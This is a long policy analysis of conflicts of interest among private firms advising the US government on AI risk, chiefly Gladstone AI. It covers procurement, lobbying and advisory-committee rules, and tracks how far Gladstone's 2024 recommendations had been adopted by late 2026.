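The fee alone gave little reason to frighten anyone. It came to about $6,400 a month for each author before expenses, and people with their skills could easily have earned more elsewhere. The credential from doing the study was probably worth more. Gladstone AI used the study to sell its services, mentioning it in the opening sentence of its June 2024 press release, next to its work for the Air Force.

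Advice would tend to be biased toward concern even if every firm were honest. Suppose ten firms brief an office, and half of them think the danger is overblown. Only the firms that think the danger is serious give the office a reason to commission a study, and they are also more likely to apply to write it. The office will therefore probably hire one of them.

An office can correct for this bias by paying a skeptic to review the draft. Gladstone's workshops with government weapons specialists were better than no review, but the firm organized them and decided what to do with the criticism.

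### Recommending the training that a firm sells

A study can also help an adviser sell other services. Its author may conclude that officials don't understand the subject and recommend training, while working for one of the few companies with a course ready to teach. In the State Department plan, Harris and colleagues wrote that understanding of advanced AI across government was "uneven" and proposed education and training as part of the remedy. Training is also Gladstone's main registered business.

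Mark Beall, the study's third author, favored this remedy before he had a company that could sell it. According to *Mark Beall*, a faculty biography from the Thunderbird School of Global Management, he was the first director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, where he led the design of the Defense Department's AI education strategy. It also describes him as a leader in public-sector sales and lists a job at Amazon Web Services. His career therefore supports both a generous reading, that he had good reason to think officials needed teaching, and a suspicious one, that he knew how the government buys such teaching.

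The best reply to the suspicion is that almost any adviser would have recommended training. In October 2022, the month of the State Department's tender, President Biden signed a law requiring AI training for federal procurement staff. If every adviser with a course to sell would have recommended training, and so would nine in ten advisers with nothing to sell, then the recommendation is very weak evidence that its author had a course to sell.

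The details of a firm's proposal would be better evidence of bias, since a firm that wanted the business might propose a large budget or a long syllabus, or favor outside contractors over the government's own schools. Zvi Mowshowitz thought Gladstone's syllabus was too long for officials to absorb, but a firm might also write an overlong syllabus out of enthusiasm for the subject.

Disclosure would have helped readers judge this for themselves. The plan's executive summary includes the firm's name, the authors and an email address, but not the fact that the firm sells training. The bureau presumably knew, since Gladstone had briefed it, but a congressional aide who found the summary online might not have. The June 2024 press release did list the company's training, products and consulting, below its policy recommendations. The list was advertising, but readers could still connect the company's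 business with its advice.

### Selling software to the agencies a firm advises

An adviser that sells software wants its customers' goodwill, so it has a reason not to criticize how they use AI. It also has an interest in its suppliers, because its products depend on them. Gladstone built its Air Force application on GPT-4, a model made by a company whose safety practices Gladstone's study judged.

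There is little sign that the supplier relationship softened the study, since its example cap on training might have covered GPT-4 itself.

The possibility that Gladstone held back criticism of its customer is harder to rule out. The executive summary recommends safeguards for "adoption" as well as development, but it does not discuss the risks of the Defense Department's own AI systems. Someone who sells AI to the Air Force has no commercial reason to raise that subject. However, the State Department had asked about proliferation and the dangers of advanced research, which is probably enough to explain the omission.

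The plan proposed a government office called the "AI Observatory", and a vendor directory gives the same name to Gladstone's contract-search tool. The shared name is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. An office that watched AI developers might well have hired outside analysts, and Gladstone would have been an obvious candidate, but almost any body that a specialist firm proposes in its own field might hire that firm.

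The flight-testing contract is a weak example of advice leading to sales. It came more than a year after the study, and there is no public sign that the buyers had read Gladstone's reports or attended its briefings. Gladstone's reputation may have helped, but its earlier work for the Air Force would have helped too.

### What Gladstone says about its independence

Gladstone AI argues that it is independent because it has no outside funding, no affiliation with interested organizations and "primarily government revenue". It says it avoids venture capital, which would exclude the usual institutional investors. Jeremie Harris also told VentureBeat that the State Department had asked the firm to be a "neutral source of expert technical analysis".

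Outsiders can partly check the claim that Gladstone.AI is independent. HigherGov lists Gladstone.AI, Inc. as a for-profit parent company with no corporation above it, which is consistent with the claim and makes it unlikely that an AI company owns the firm. But the listing doesn't name shareholders, so it wouldn't show a minority investor.

American companies that sell shares privately often have to file a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Such a notice could disprove the claim about investors, but the lack of one would not confirm it, because some sales are exempt and some companies fail to file. Donations are even harder to trace, because for-profit companies do not publish lists of their donors.

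The federal awards traced to Gladstone are consistent with its claim to depend "primarily" on government. But the firm does not publish accounts, so outsiders cannot tell what share of its income the awards represent. The claim also leaves room for private customers, though Gladstone has not publicly named any.

Whether the claim about affiliation is true depends on what "affiliation" means. A company that buys access to OpenAI's models is not normally an affiliate of OpenAI, and a founder's friendships with laboratory staff are not an affiliation either. Harris could be truthful about formal ties and still leave out relationships that a careful official would want to know about.

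Even if these claims are all accurate, they cover only some of the interests that could bias the firm's advice. A firm without investors or donors has nobody pressing it to grow quickly or support a cause, but it also has less other income if an agency stops buying its services. Gladstone's business model therefore reduces the risk that AI companies or philanthropists will influence its advice, but increases the risk that its government customers will.

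The firm also called its series for Congress "objective" in the same release that urged Congress to strengthen licensing and liability. An objective inquiry can end in a strong recommendation, but "objective" is the seller's description of its own work and gives readers no extra reason to believe the advice.

### Mark Beall's super PAC

Beall was still Gladstone's chief executive in January 2024, when VentureBeat interviewed him about the influence of effective altruism in Washington. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good it can, and many of its members fear AI. Beall later shared the article on X and wrote that "common sense safeguards are needed urgently before we get an AI 9/11". He had left the firm by March 11, when Gladstone published the study he had co-written, and he launched Americans for AI Safety that same day.

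Beall said the group was, as far as he knew, the first super PAC devoted to AI safety. He founded it with Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, and they described it as bipartisan. The group planned a national voter-education campaign. In a statement to TIME, it said it wanted to make AI safety "a key issue in the 2024 elections" and to get legislation passed by the end of that year.

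Beall said he had secured initial investments for the super PAC and hoped to raise millions of dollars, but the group did not disclose its funding commitments to TIME. When VentureBeat asked whether he would approach effective altruist organizations or well-known AI scientists, he said he wanted as large a coalition as possible and expected a diverse group of funders. Super PACs have to report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so outsiders could later learn more about the group's backers than about Gladstone's private customers. If a donor is a nonprofit, though, the original source of the money may stay hidden.

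Sharon Goldman, the VentureBeat reporter, thought it strange that a political group launched on the same day as an apparently nonpolitical report. Harris answered that Gladstone was "delighted for Mark", that the PAC was "run entirely independently", and that the firm had not helped choose the launch date.

Harris's statement is plausible, but it covers only Gladstone's side. Beall knew the study was coming, and he could have chosen his launch date to benefit from the publicity without consulting his former colleagues. He linked the two projects himself when he praised Gladstone's "academic paper" and added, "now, the real work begins." Timing a launch this way is ordinary campaigning and would not make the study less sound.

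Beall's plans while he was still writing the report matter more. Someone who intends to campaign for a law has a reason to want a government-funded study that supports it. The PAC had money and a co-founder only two weeks after Gladstone delivered the report, so Beall had probably begun planning before then. But he may have decided to campaign because the research had alarmed him, and the public record doesn't show which explanation is right. The other two authors did not join him at the PAC.

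The sums in AI politics have since grown. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes a nonprofit that advocates stronger AI oversight and has ties to three PACs, one Democratic, one Republican and one bipartisan. Anthropic gave the group $20 million. An adviser who leaves for a campaign like this could come to depend on money from a developer whose safety he used to assess. There is no public sign that any of this money reached Gladstone. Axios also describes the group as a competitor to super PACs that oppose candidates who favor regulation, so political money creates interests on both sides of the regulation debate.

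### Firms that work for AI developers

A firm that tests models for their developers can learn things that officials can't. But it may be tempted to describe the results gently to keep the developer as a client, or to emphasize the danger to get more testing work. If a test goes wrong, the firm and the developer may both prefer an explanation that embarrasses neither of them. Confidentiality terms can also stop an honest tester from telling officials what it found.

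Gryphon Scientific worked for both government and industry. Federal agencies had long hired it to study biological risks. The National Institutes of Health, for example, commissioned its 2016 analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous. In 2023, while Rocco Casagrande advised the White House and the Senate, the firm was also testing language models with Anthropic and other developers, presumably for a fee.

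Casagrande disclosed this work to the senators, but no public transcript shows whether he also told the White House officials. His warning could have brought Gryphon more testing work, but it was unflattering to the companies whose products he was testing. The later trial found no clear benefit to novices, but disinterested experts had shared his fears, so the result doesn't show that his advice was biased. Deloitte bought Gryphon's business in 2024, and a consultancy of that size has many more clients whose interests an official might need to know about.

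Irregular, a security company formerly called Pattern Labs, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic have cited its work in the safety documents they publish with new models. In 2025 it announced $80 million in funding from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures. It therefore has both outside interests that Gladstone says it avoids, although its main investors and its work for developers are public.

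There is less public record of Irregular's advice to the US government. Its clearest contribution to policy is through its chief executive, Dan Lahav, who co-wrote the RAND study on protecting model weights. Irregular could profit if AI companies take the study's warning seriously, although readers can check the published reasoning.

Gray Swan sells tools and tests for finding weaknesses in AI systems, and developers including OpenAI and Anthropic have used its work. Dan Hendrycks, a co-founder, also runs the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire independent auditors. When Gray Swan launched in July 2024, critics pointed out that it might profit from such a rule.

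Hendrycks gave up his stake, saying he wanted to send a clear signal, and challenged the bill's venture-capital opponents to do the same. He continued to support the bill until Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and he had been warning about AI for years before the company existed. This is some evidence that the stake had not determined his position, though it may still have influenced details of his advice. The critics had identified a real interest but had not shown that it was why he supported the audit rule.

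Another Gray Swan co-founder, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and sits on its safety committee. OpenAI announced the appointment, but an official who relied on Gray Swan's tests of OpenAI's models would still want to know about it.

| Firm | Who paid | Whom it advised | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone AI | Mainly government, by its own account | State Department, Congress and other officials | Some federal awards and its own statements about funding |
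| Gryphon Scientific | Federal agencies and, presumably, AI developers | White House and Senate | Its work with developers, which Casagrande disclosed to the Senate |
| Irregular | AI developers and venture investors | Mainly developers; its chief executive co-wrote a RAND study | Its lead investors and some of its clients |
| Gray Swan | Customers that include AI developers | Developers; Hendrycks separately backed a California bill | Hendrycks's stake and his decision to give it up |

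### Evidence that an interest changed the advice

The most direct evidence of bias would be a draft or an email showing that a firm changed a finding to please a customer. No such evidence about any of these four firms has become public. An outsider can still check whether the adviser held the same view before the money arrived, whether it gave advice that could lose it business, and whether people with nothing to sell reached the same conclusion.

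Gladstone does fairly well on the first two criteria. The Harrises were warning officials before they won the State Department award, and their 2024 plan could have angered the laboratories they relied on. Gladstone's record on the third is mixed, because the State Department's advisory board backed its concern about weapons but not its claims about loss of control.

The most suggestive evidence against the firm is that its first report proposed a regulator and its second, written for a new administration, did not. A firm that gets most of its revenue from the government would have had a commercial reason to drop the proposal.

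It would also have had honest reasons, since advice that an administration is certain to reject does little good. The Harrises also kept their warning about loss of control, though they could have dropped it. The change is consistent with commercial bias but doesn't establish it. If there was bias, it may have come more from wanting to give officials advice they would accept than from wanting to frighten them.

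## Whether conflict-of-interest rules reach these briefings

Federal procurement rules require an agency to address a conflict of interest when other work could bias a contractor's advice, even if there is no proof that money changed that advice.

These rules apply to contracts, though, and an unpaid briefing is not a contract. The State Department's award to Gladstone was probably not one either, because the bureau had advertised a cooperative agreement. Separate laws cover advisory committees, lobbying, testimony and former officials, but a small firm could brief officials for years without those laws requiring it to disclose anything.

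### How the procurement rules work

The main rules are in *Subpart 9.5* (2026) of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which most federal agencies follow when they buy goods and services. The rules aim to stop contractors from holding roles that might bias their judgment and to prevent unfair competitive advantages. Lawyers now distinguish three kinds of conflict that the subpart does not name. These developed through case law, according to *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*, a guide to recent changes in the Regulation by the law firm Fox Rothschild.

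A firm has impaired objectivity if its advice can affect its own or its clients' income, as when it assesses a model developed by one of its customers. Biased ground rules occur when a firm helps write the requirements for work it then competes to do. Unequal access to information occurs when a firm learns something non-public through government work, such as a rival's prices, and can use it in a later competition.

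The contracting officer, who awards and manages an agency's contracts, must look for these conflicts as early as possible and "avoid, neutralize, or mitigate" any significant ones before awarding a contract. The subpart does not define the three verbs separately. An agency might avoid a conflict by hiring a different firm, neutralize an information advantage by giving every bidder the same information, or mitigate a conflict by having an independent subcontractor do the sensitive work. The usual remedy is to bar the firm from certain future contracts until a fixed date or event.

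If no remedy works, the agency can deny the firm the contract after giving it reasons and a chance to respond. The head of the agency or a senior delegate can instead waive the rule in writing because applying it would not be in the government's interest. The waiver goes into the contract file, and the subpart does not require the agency to publish it.

The system depends heavily on what the contracting officer knows. The officer is supposed to start with the government's own files and other readily available sources. The Regulation has no standard clause that makes bidders list their other clients, though some agencies, including the Environmental Protection Agency and the Energy Department, have written their own disclosure clauses. An officer at another agency might not discover that an adviser on AI risk also tests models for AI companies.

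Another rule is hard to apply to the way Gladstone gathered information. A contractor that obtains other companies' proprietary information while advising the government must sign agreements with those companies to protect it, and the contracting officer must collect copies. An AI laboratory can't sign such an agreement if it doesn't know that its employees have shared its secrets.

### McKinsey and the 2022 Act

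The best-known recent conflict of this kind involved the management consultancy McKinsey, which advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) while advising Purdue Pharma and other opioid makers that the agency regulated. In April 2022, majority staff of the House oversight committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid makers on related subjects, some at the same time. The FDA had paid the firm more than $140 million since 2008.

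McKinsey replied that its FDA work concerned the agency's organization and operations, not decisions about particular drugs. In December 2024, it agreed to pay $650 million to resolve federal investigations of its work for Purdue. The settlement covered an allegation that McKinsey had failed to tell the FDA about its conflicts.

In December 2022, Congress passed the *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act*, which required the officials who maintain the Regulation to define the three kinds of conflict, write clauses making contractors disclose them, and add examples. One example had to involve a regulator that hires a consultancy whose employees are also working for a company the regulator oversees.

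The Act doesn't name McKinsey, but that example closely matches the firm's work for the FDA. According to Chvotkin's *New Law Requires FAR Changes on Organizational Conflicts of Interest*, two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the bill in March 2022. That was a month before the House report but several months after journalists had revealed the overlap. The wording and the dates make it very likely that the case influenced the bill, but this is an inference.

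Gryphon Scientific is the closest parallel among the AI advisers, because it tested models for developers while its executive chair advised the White House and senators. But nobody he advised could approve or ban a model, and he disclosed the work to the Senate. The parallel would be much closer if Congress let an agency license AI developers. *Subpart 9.5* already has an example for that situation, in which a contractor helps a regulator design a licensing system. The contractor should not advise any applicant during that work or for a reasonable period afterward.

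### The unfinished reform

The Act's 18-month deadline expired in June 2024. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA published a draft more than six months late, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (2025). It was their second attempt at a general reform, after one they proposed in 2011 and withdrew ten years later.

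The draft would shift much of the burden of disclosure to bidders. If the work might create a conflict of interest, a bidder would have to disclose all relevant information about the conflict, explain how it planned to deal with it, and report any new conflict that arose after the award. An adviser on AI risk, for example, might have to disclose payments from AI developers. The contracting officer could list in advance the kinds of clients that might create a conflict.

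The draft is more lenient in other ways. An agency could hire a firm whose objectivity might be impaired if it decided that the benefit outweighed the risk. A bureau with no AI experts of its own might easily decide this about the only firm that seemed to understand the subject. Contracting officers would also need "hard facts" to disqualify a bidder, not "innuendo and supposition". A firm's contract with an AI company would meet that standard, but a suspicion that the firm had exaggerated a danger to win more work would not.

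The reform stalled when the Trump administration began rewriting the whole Regulation in 2025. Fox Rothschild reports that the rewritten part on business ethics left out the January 2025 proposal, and that the officials in charge planned to issue a policy on it later. A September 2025 government list of pending rules still included the proposal (Federal Register, 2025).

The rewrite left the old conflict-of-interest rules almost unchanged. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new texts, shows that most changes to this subpart replaced "shall" with "must". GSA told its purchasing staff to follow the rewritten part instead of the codified one, so two versions were in use, but the difference has little practical effect on conflicts of interest.

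In June 2026, the government issued four proposals to make parts of the rewrite permanent. The list published by the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy does not include the part containing the conflict rules. In *OMB Advances Revolutionary FAR Overhaul with Formal Publication of Regulatory Changes* (2026), the White House promised two more packages to cover the rest of the Regulation. The government does not appear to have issued a final rule carrying out the 2022 Act. In late 2026, contracting officers were therefore still working with essentially the same conflict rules as in October 2022, when the State Department advertised its study.

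### Briefing an agency before a tender

*Subpart 9.5* generally bars a contractor from supplying services if it prepared, or helped to prepare, the work statement used in the competition for them. A work statement is the document in which an agency describes what it wants to buy. The ban also applies if the contractor provided material leading "directly, predictably, and without delay" to the work statement. It does not apply if the contractor is the sole supplier, if it took part in the development and design work, or if more than one contractor helped to prepare the statement.

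A general briefing about AI risk would rarely meet that test. Gladstone came across the bureau in late 2021, and the tender appeared in October 2022, so even a briefing that inspired the tender may have come too early to count. The case for a ban would be much stronger if Gladstone had sent the bureau a list of research questions that it copied into the notice a few weeks later, but nobody has produced evidence that this happened.

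The distinction makes sense because a firm that drafts a tender can choose requirements that only it can meet, such as five years' experience of interviewing AI researchers. A firm that gives a briefing leaves the agency to decide what it wants and how to compare the bids. Agencies also need to talk to suppliers to find out what they can buy. If every conversation disqualified the supplier, an agency could buy only from firms it had not consulted.

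However, a briefing can have more influence than a draft work statement. Writing a work statement affects who wins a contract the agency already wants, while a briefing may convince the agency to want one. Procurement law mostly treats that kind of persuasion as ordinary selling.

The 2025 proposal would make this boundary firmer. It defines biased ground rules as influence that a firm gains "as part of its performance of a Government contract", so an unpaid briefing would fall outside the definition. Its definition of unequal access covers only non-public information that originated with the government, and specifically excludes what a firm learns from its own market research or private business contacts. Any advantage that Gladstone's friends at the AI laboratories gave it over other applicants would have been lawful.

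### The $250,000 award

In October 2022, an agency could generally use simplified purchasing procedures for contracts of up to $250,000. Gladstone's award was exactly that amount, so it would have qualified if it had been a procurement contract. Simplified procedures mean less paperwork and less formal competition, but the conflict rules would still have applied, because *Subpart 9.5* covers every kind of acquisition and sets no minimum value.

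The 2025 proposal would change that by exempting contracts at or below the simplified threshold, which rose to $350,000 in October 2025. It invited comments on whether to cover small contracts that could lead to much larger ones, such as a cheap study that recommends an expensive program.

The form of the award mattered more than its size because Subpart 9.5 covers procurement contracts, not cooperative agreements. The federal rules on grants and cooperative agreements require agencies to adopt conflict-of-interest policies and recipients to disclose possible conflicts to the agency in writing. They contain no detailed ban like the one on work statements, and the public doesn't normally see the disclosures.

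A cooperative agreement also removes a check on conflicts of interest. A company that loses a procurement contract can protest to GAO or sue, and its lawyers have good reason to look for conflicts. GAO generally does not hear protests about cooperative agreements unless the protester argues that the agency should have used a contract.

Such an argument would have had some merit here. By law, a cooperative agreement should mainly support a public purpose, but this study was meant to help the bureau decide whether to monitor AI, which looks like buying something for its own use. The bureau may, however, have seen the study as support for nonproliferation research more generally, and the public notice doesn't show which view is right.

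### Recommending services that a firm sells

One example in *Subpart 9.5* is very close to the complaint about Gladstone's training business. An agency hires a company to plan scientific and technical training for its staff, endorses the company's curriculum, and includes it in a request for proposals to conduct the training. The company is then barred from winning the training contract.

The 2024 plan recommended AI training across government and proposed a syllabus. If an agency had copied the syllabus into a tender, its contracting officer would have had good reason to exclude Gladstone. The cooperative agreement would have made the case for exclusion less clear, because the example assumes that the company wrote the plan under a contract. The officer would still have had to check the new tender for conflicts.

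No agency is known to have done this, though little is public about the Air Force award that was probably for training. The example also only stops an adviser from winning work that grows out of its own plan. A firm that sells training could still recommend training in general and then sell an existing course to another agency.

The 2025 proposal comes closer to covering the recommendation itself. It lists any advice as a likely conflict if it could lead an agency to buy particular goods or services that the adviser might supply. A contracting officer would still have to decide whether "more AI training" is particular enough.

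### Advisory committees

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 lets the public scrutinize outside groups that advise the executive branch. A committee that an agency sets up or "utilizes" to get advice needs a charter and a fairly balanced membership. It must usually announce its meetings, open them to the public and release its records, though it can close meetings that deal with classified material.

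The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence began holding its full meetings in public after a court ruled that the advisory committee law applied to it. Congress created the commission in 2018 to advise the president and Congress. Its chairman was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and its members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, all of which sell to the government. The commission did most of its early work in private, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued. Trevor McFadden, a federal district judge, ruled in December 2019 that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that the advisory committee law also applied.

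Its members arguably had larger commercial interests than Gladstone did, but outsiders could see who they were and eventually hear them deliberate. The State Department's International Security Advisory Board, which was studying AI around the same time as Gladstone, is also subject to the advisory committee law, although it often meets in closed session.

The law generally does not cover a panel set up by a contractor. In *Food Chemical News v. Young* (1990), a federal appeals court held that the law did not apply to a group of experts assembled by a scientific federation under an FDA contract, because the federation had set up the panel and the agency did not control it. Gladstone chose and interviewed its own experts, so the law almost certainly did not cover its project. The law probably did not cover Gladstone's workshops with government weapons specialists either, since it exempts groups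 made up entirely of federal employees.

If the bureau had chosen the 200 interviewees itself and asked them for joint recommendations, it would probably have had to open the process to the public. That might have exposed the insiders who would speak only anonymously. The exemption for contractors therefore protects some useful candor, but it also lets an agency get similar advice with far less public scrutiny.

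### Lobbying, testimony and former officials

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires some people who try to influence federal policy to register and file quarterly reports. It covers contact with members of Congress and all their staff. In the executive branch, it covers contact with the president, White House staff, political appointees and the most senior military officers, but not most career civil servants. Briefings to a bureau's career staff therefore don't count as lobbying contacts, even if the briefer hopes they will lead to a contract.

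Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a company's employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one covered contact and spend at least 20 percent of their working time over three months, or about 13 working days, on lobbying and preparing for it. In 2024, a company that lobbied for itself had to register only if it also spent more than $14,000 on lobbying in a quarter. That threshold has since risen to $16,000. The Act exempts testimony to a congressional committee, communications that a federal contract requires, and written answers to an official's request for specific information.

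Gladstone's "Safety Forward" series urged Congress to adopt licensing and liability rules. Publishing a policy guide on a website is not a lobbying contact, but meeting congressional staff to recommend legislation generally is. The announcement of the series doesn't state how much time or money the firm spent on such meetings, so it is unclear whether the firm had to register to lobby. Even a registered firm reports only the subject of its lobbying, the bodies it contacted and its approximate spending, not what it told them.

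The House of Representatives has a stricter rule for hearings. Witnesses from outside government must disclose federal contracts and grants from the previous 36 months that relate to the hearing's subject, along with related money from foreign governments. They must also disclose whether they are officers or advisers of an organization with an interest in the subject. Committees publish the disclosure forms. Jack Cable would have had to complete one before he testified about AI security in June 2026.

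The form leaves out most payments from private American companies, so a witness whose firm tests models for AI developers might not have to list those fees. The rule also applies only to hearings, not to roundtables or private briefings, so it probably did not apply when Mark Beall spoke at the House roundtable in April 2026. The Senate has no equivalent rule that covers all its committees, and the forum where Casagrande disclosed his work for developers was not a formal hearing.

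Beall used to work at the Pentagon, so limits on former officials may also be relevant. A criminal statute permanently bars former officials from representing anyone before the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter that they handled personally. Senior officials also cannot try to influence their old department on anyone else's behalf for a year after leaving. Some officials who made decisions on contracts worth more than $10 million cannot take pay from the winning contractor for a year.

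These rules would not have stopped Beall from discussing AI risk with the State Department, because the department was not his former employer and general policy is not a specific matter between named parties. They would have been more relevant if he had helped the Pentagon design a particular training contract and then represented Gladstone in a bid for it, but there is no public sign that he did.

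### The rules applied step by step

Suppose a firm briefs a bureau for free, wins the contract for the study that follows, recommends training it sells, and then briefs Congress. The table shows which rules apply at each step.

| Step | Main rules | Do they apply? | What the public could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid briefing to a bureau | Procurement conflict rules; lobbying and advisory committee laws | Usually not. The lobbying law may apply if senior political officials attend | Often nothing, though anyone can request the agency's records |
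| Tender for a study | Ban on bidders who helped to write the work statement | For a procurement contract, yes, but a general briefing rarely triggers the ban | The notice, but not who suggested it |
| Award to the briefer | Procurement conflict rules, or grant rules for a cooperative agreement | Yes; one set or the other | The recipient and amount, but rarely any review of conflicts |
| Report recommending training | Ban on winning training that the firm planned | Not to the recommendation; possibly to a later training contract | The report, if someone publishes it |
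| Later briefing to Congress | Lobbying law; House rule on witnesses | Lobbying law above the thresholds; House rule only at a hearing | Lobbying reports or a witness form, if required; otherwise often nothing |

The Freedom of Information Act could fill some of the gaps. A requester could ask the State Department for the slides from Gladstone's briefings, the Department's emails with the firm before October 2022 and any conflict disclosures. The Department could withhold confidential commercial information and some internal deliberations. Congress is exempt from the Act, so a requester could not use it to get equivalent records from a congressional office.

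### Official scrutiny of the advisers

Neither GAO nor any inspector general or congressional committee appears to have published a review of Gladstone's or any other private firm's advice to the government on AI risk. GAO's study of 13 AI purchases did not cover advice. The lack of a review is not evidence that the firms followed conflict-of-interest rules, because nobody with access to the contract files has reported what they contain.

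Gladstone's award was unlikely to be investigated, because it was worth less than a five-hundredth of what the FDA paid McKinsey and unsuccessful applicants had little opportunity to protest. The flight-testing contract is much larger and falls under the procurement rules, but the Air Force received only one bid, so no losing bidder could challenge it.

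## Whether briefings change what officials believe and do

Private briefings rarely leave a public record, so outsiders usually have to guess their effect from what officials did afterward. Most evidence about Gladstone's influence is of this kind and is easy to overinterpret.

### Four kinds of influence

A briefing can draw attention, so that an office that had ignored AI starts asking about it. It can change officials' beliefs about how likely a disaster is. It can change the wording of a notice or bill to include the firm's terms or arguments. And it can change decisions, leading officials to spend, regulate or vote differently than they would have without it.

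A briefing can change an official's attention, beliefs or actions without changing the others. An official might leave much more worried but do nothing because the remedy belongs to another department. She might also use a firm's phrase to describe a policy she had already chosen. Gladstone's strongest case is that it drew officials' attention, since the State Department bureau it briefed later paid for a study, although according to Jeremie Harris the team was already interested.

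A policy that matches a firm's recommendation is weak evidence that the firm caused it. Officials may have heard the idea from someone else, or reacted to the same events as the firm. If a firm makes dozens of recommendations, one will also eventually match a policy by chance.

Officials can also influence the firms that brief them. In their 2025 report, Harris and Harris wrote that they had spoken to dozens of congressional offices to find the "Overton window", the range of policies that politicians consider acceptable. A firm that does this may end up recommending what officials already favor. If Congress then acts as the firm recommended, the match may only reflect what the firm learned from officials, not its influence on them.

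To establish influence, a researcher needs some idea of what the same officials, or similar ones, would have done without the briefing.

### The 2024 recommendations by late 2026

Washington has adopted little of Gladstone's 2024 plan. The table gives the closest measure to each of the main recommendations.

| Recommendation | Closest measure by late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on training above a compute threshold | State laws that use a threshold to decide which developers have safety duties | No ban |
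| Licenses for frontier developers | Government review of models before release | Voluntary review adopted; mandatory review proposed; licensing ruled out by the White House |
| Liability for developers | Senate bill on lawsuits over defective AI products | Proposed |
| Whistleblower protection | California law of 2025; federal bills | Adopted in California; proposed federally |
| Tighter export controls on chips | Federal rule of January 2025 on chips and model weights | Adopted, then withdrawn |
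| New federal agency | Review office in a Senate bill of 2024 | Proposed |

California's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times Gladstone's example cap, to publish safety plans, but it does not prohibit training such models. President Biden had set a reporting requirement at the same threshold in October 2023, four months before Gladstone delivered its plan. After the Hugging Face attack, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked AI companies to agree to slow down until safety research catches up, according to Office of Sen. Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*. Such a pact would be closer to a cap, but it would bind only the companies that signed.

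The White House considered licensing and rejected it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a framework in which developers can ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". They can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to trusted partners, which the government helps choose, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The order states that it does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A company can therefore release its model without using the framework, which was the main complaint in Office of Rep. Beyer's *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response to Trump's Latest AI Executive Order*.

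The American AI Security Act would make government review of some AI models compulsory. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before its first release and again after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days for its review, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, developers could go ahead with deployment.

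The bill comes closer to a license than anything the government has adopted, but it differs from Gladstone's plan in two ways. It would control the release of a model, whereas Gladstone wanted to control training, partly because a model can be stolen or escape before anyone releases it. The bill's reviews would also focus on weaponization risks, specifically whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill does not list loss of control, although Gottheimer named "rogue AI agents" as a subject for later legislation.

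Other bills have taken up parts of the same agenda. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want the Energy Department to review frontier models before release (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The FRONTIER Act of July 2026 would make developers publish information about their largest models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to outside review. The federal government would license the outside reviewers, not the developers. A related proposal would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models, so Congress could replace the state laws with something weaker. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

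The bills that Gladstone might claim as successes could all have been proposed without it, because others were also calling for the same measures. Sam Altman told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the country should have an agency to license powerful models, and Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a licensing body that September. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection if they warned the public. Congress has several proposals on whistleblower protection, and DLA Piper lists it among the provisions of the Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act.

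Congress has not created a new agency either. S. 5616, which senators introduced in December 2024, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, advanced chips and cloud computing. The bill combined several of the powers that Gladstone wanted, but it died when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

Export controls moved toward Gladstone's position and then away from it. The government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before it paid Gladstone. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a much broader rule covering chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, and in December Trump said he would let Nvidia sell a more powerful chip to China than the earlier limits allowed. Treating the January rule as evidence that Gladstone persuaded officials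 would also mean treating its withdrawal as evidence against that.

### Tracing words and dates

Similar wording can be better evidence of influence than similar policy, because two people are less likely to come up with the same unusual phrase independently than the same policy. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office lists terms that the Great American AI Act would define, including "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "large frontier developer". All three are defined in California's 2025 law, so the drafters probably took them from there. Gladstone's term "breakout timeline" is not on the list.

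The timing makes the case for Gladstone's influence slightly stronger with its second report, on data center security and theft by China. In June 2025, two months after the report came out, four House members introduced the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the NSA write a guide to protecting American AI from foreign adversaries. The four led an intelligence subcommittee and the House committee on China, according to Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025).

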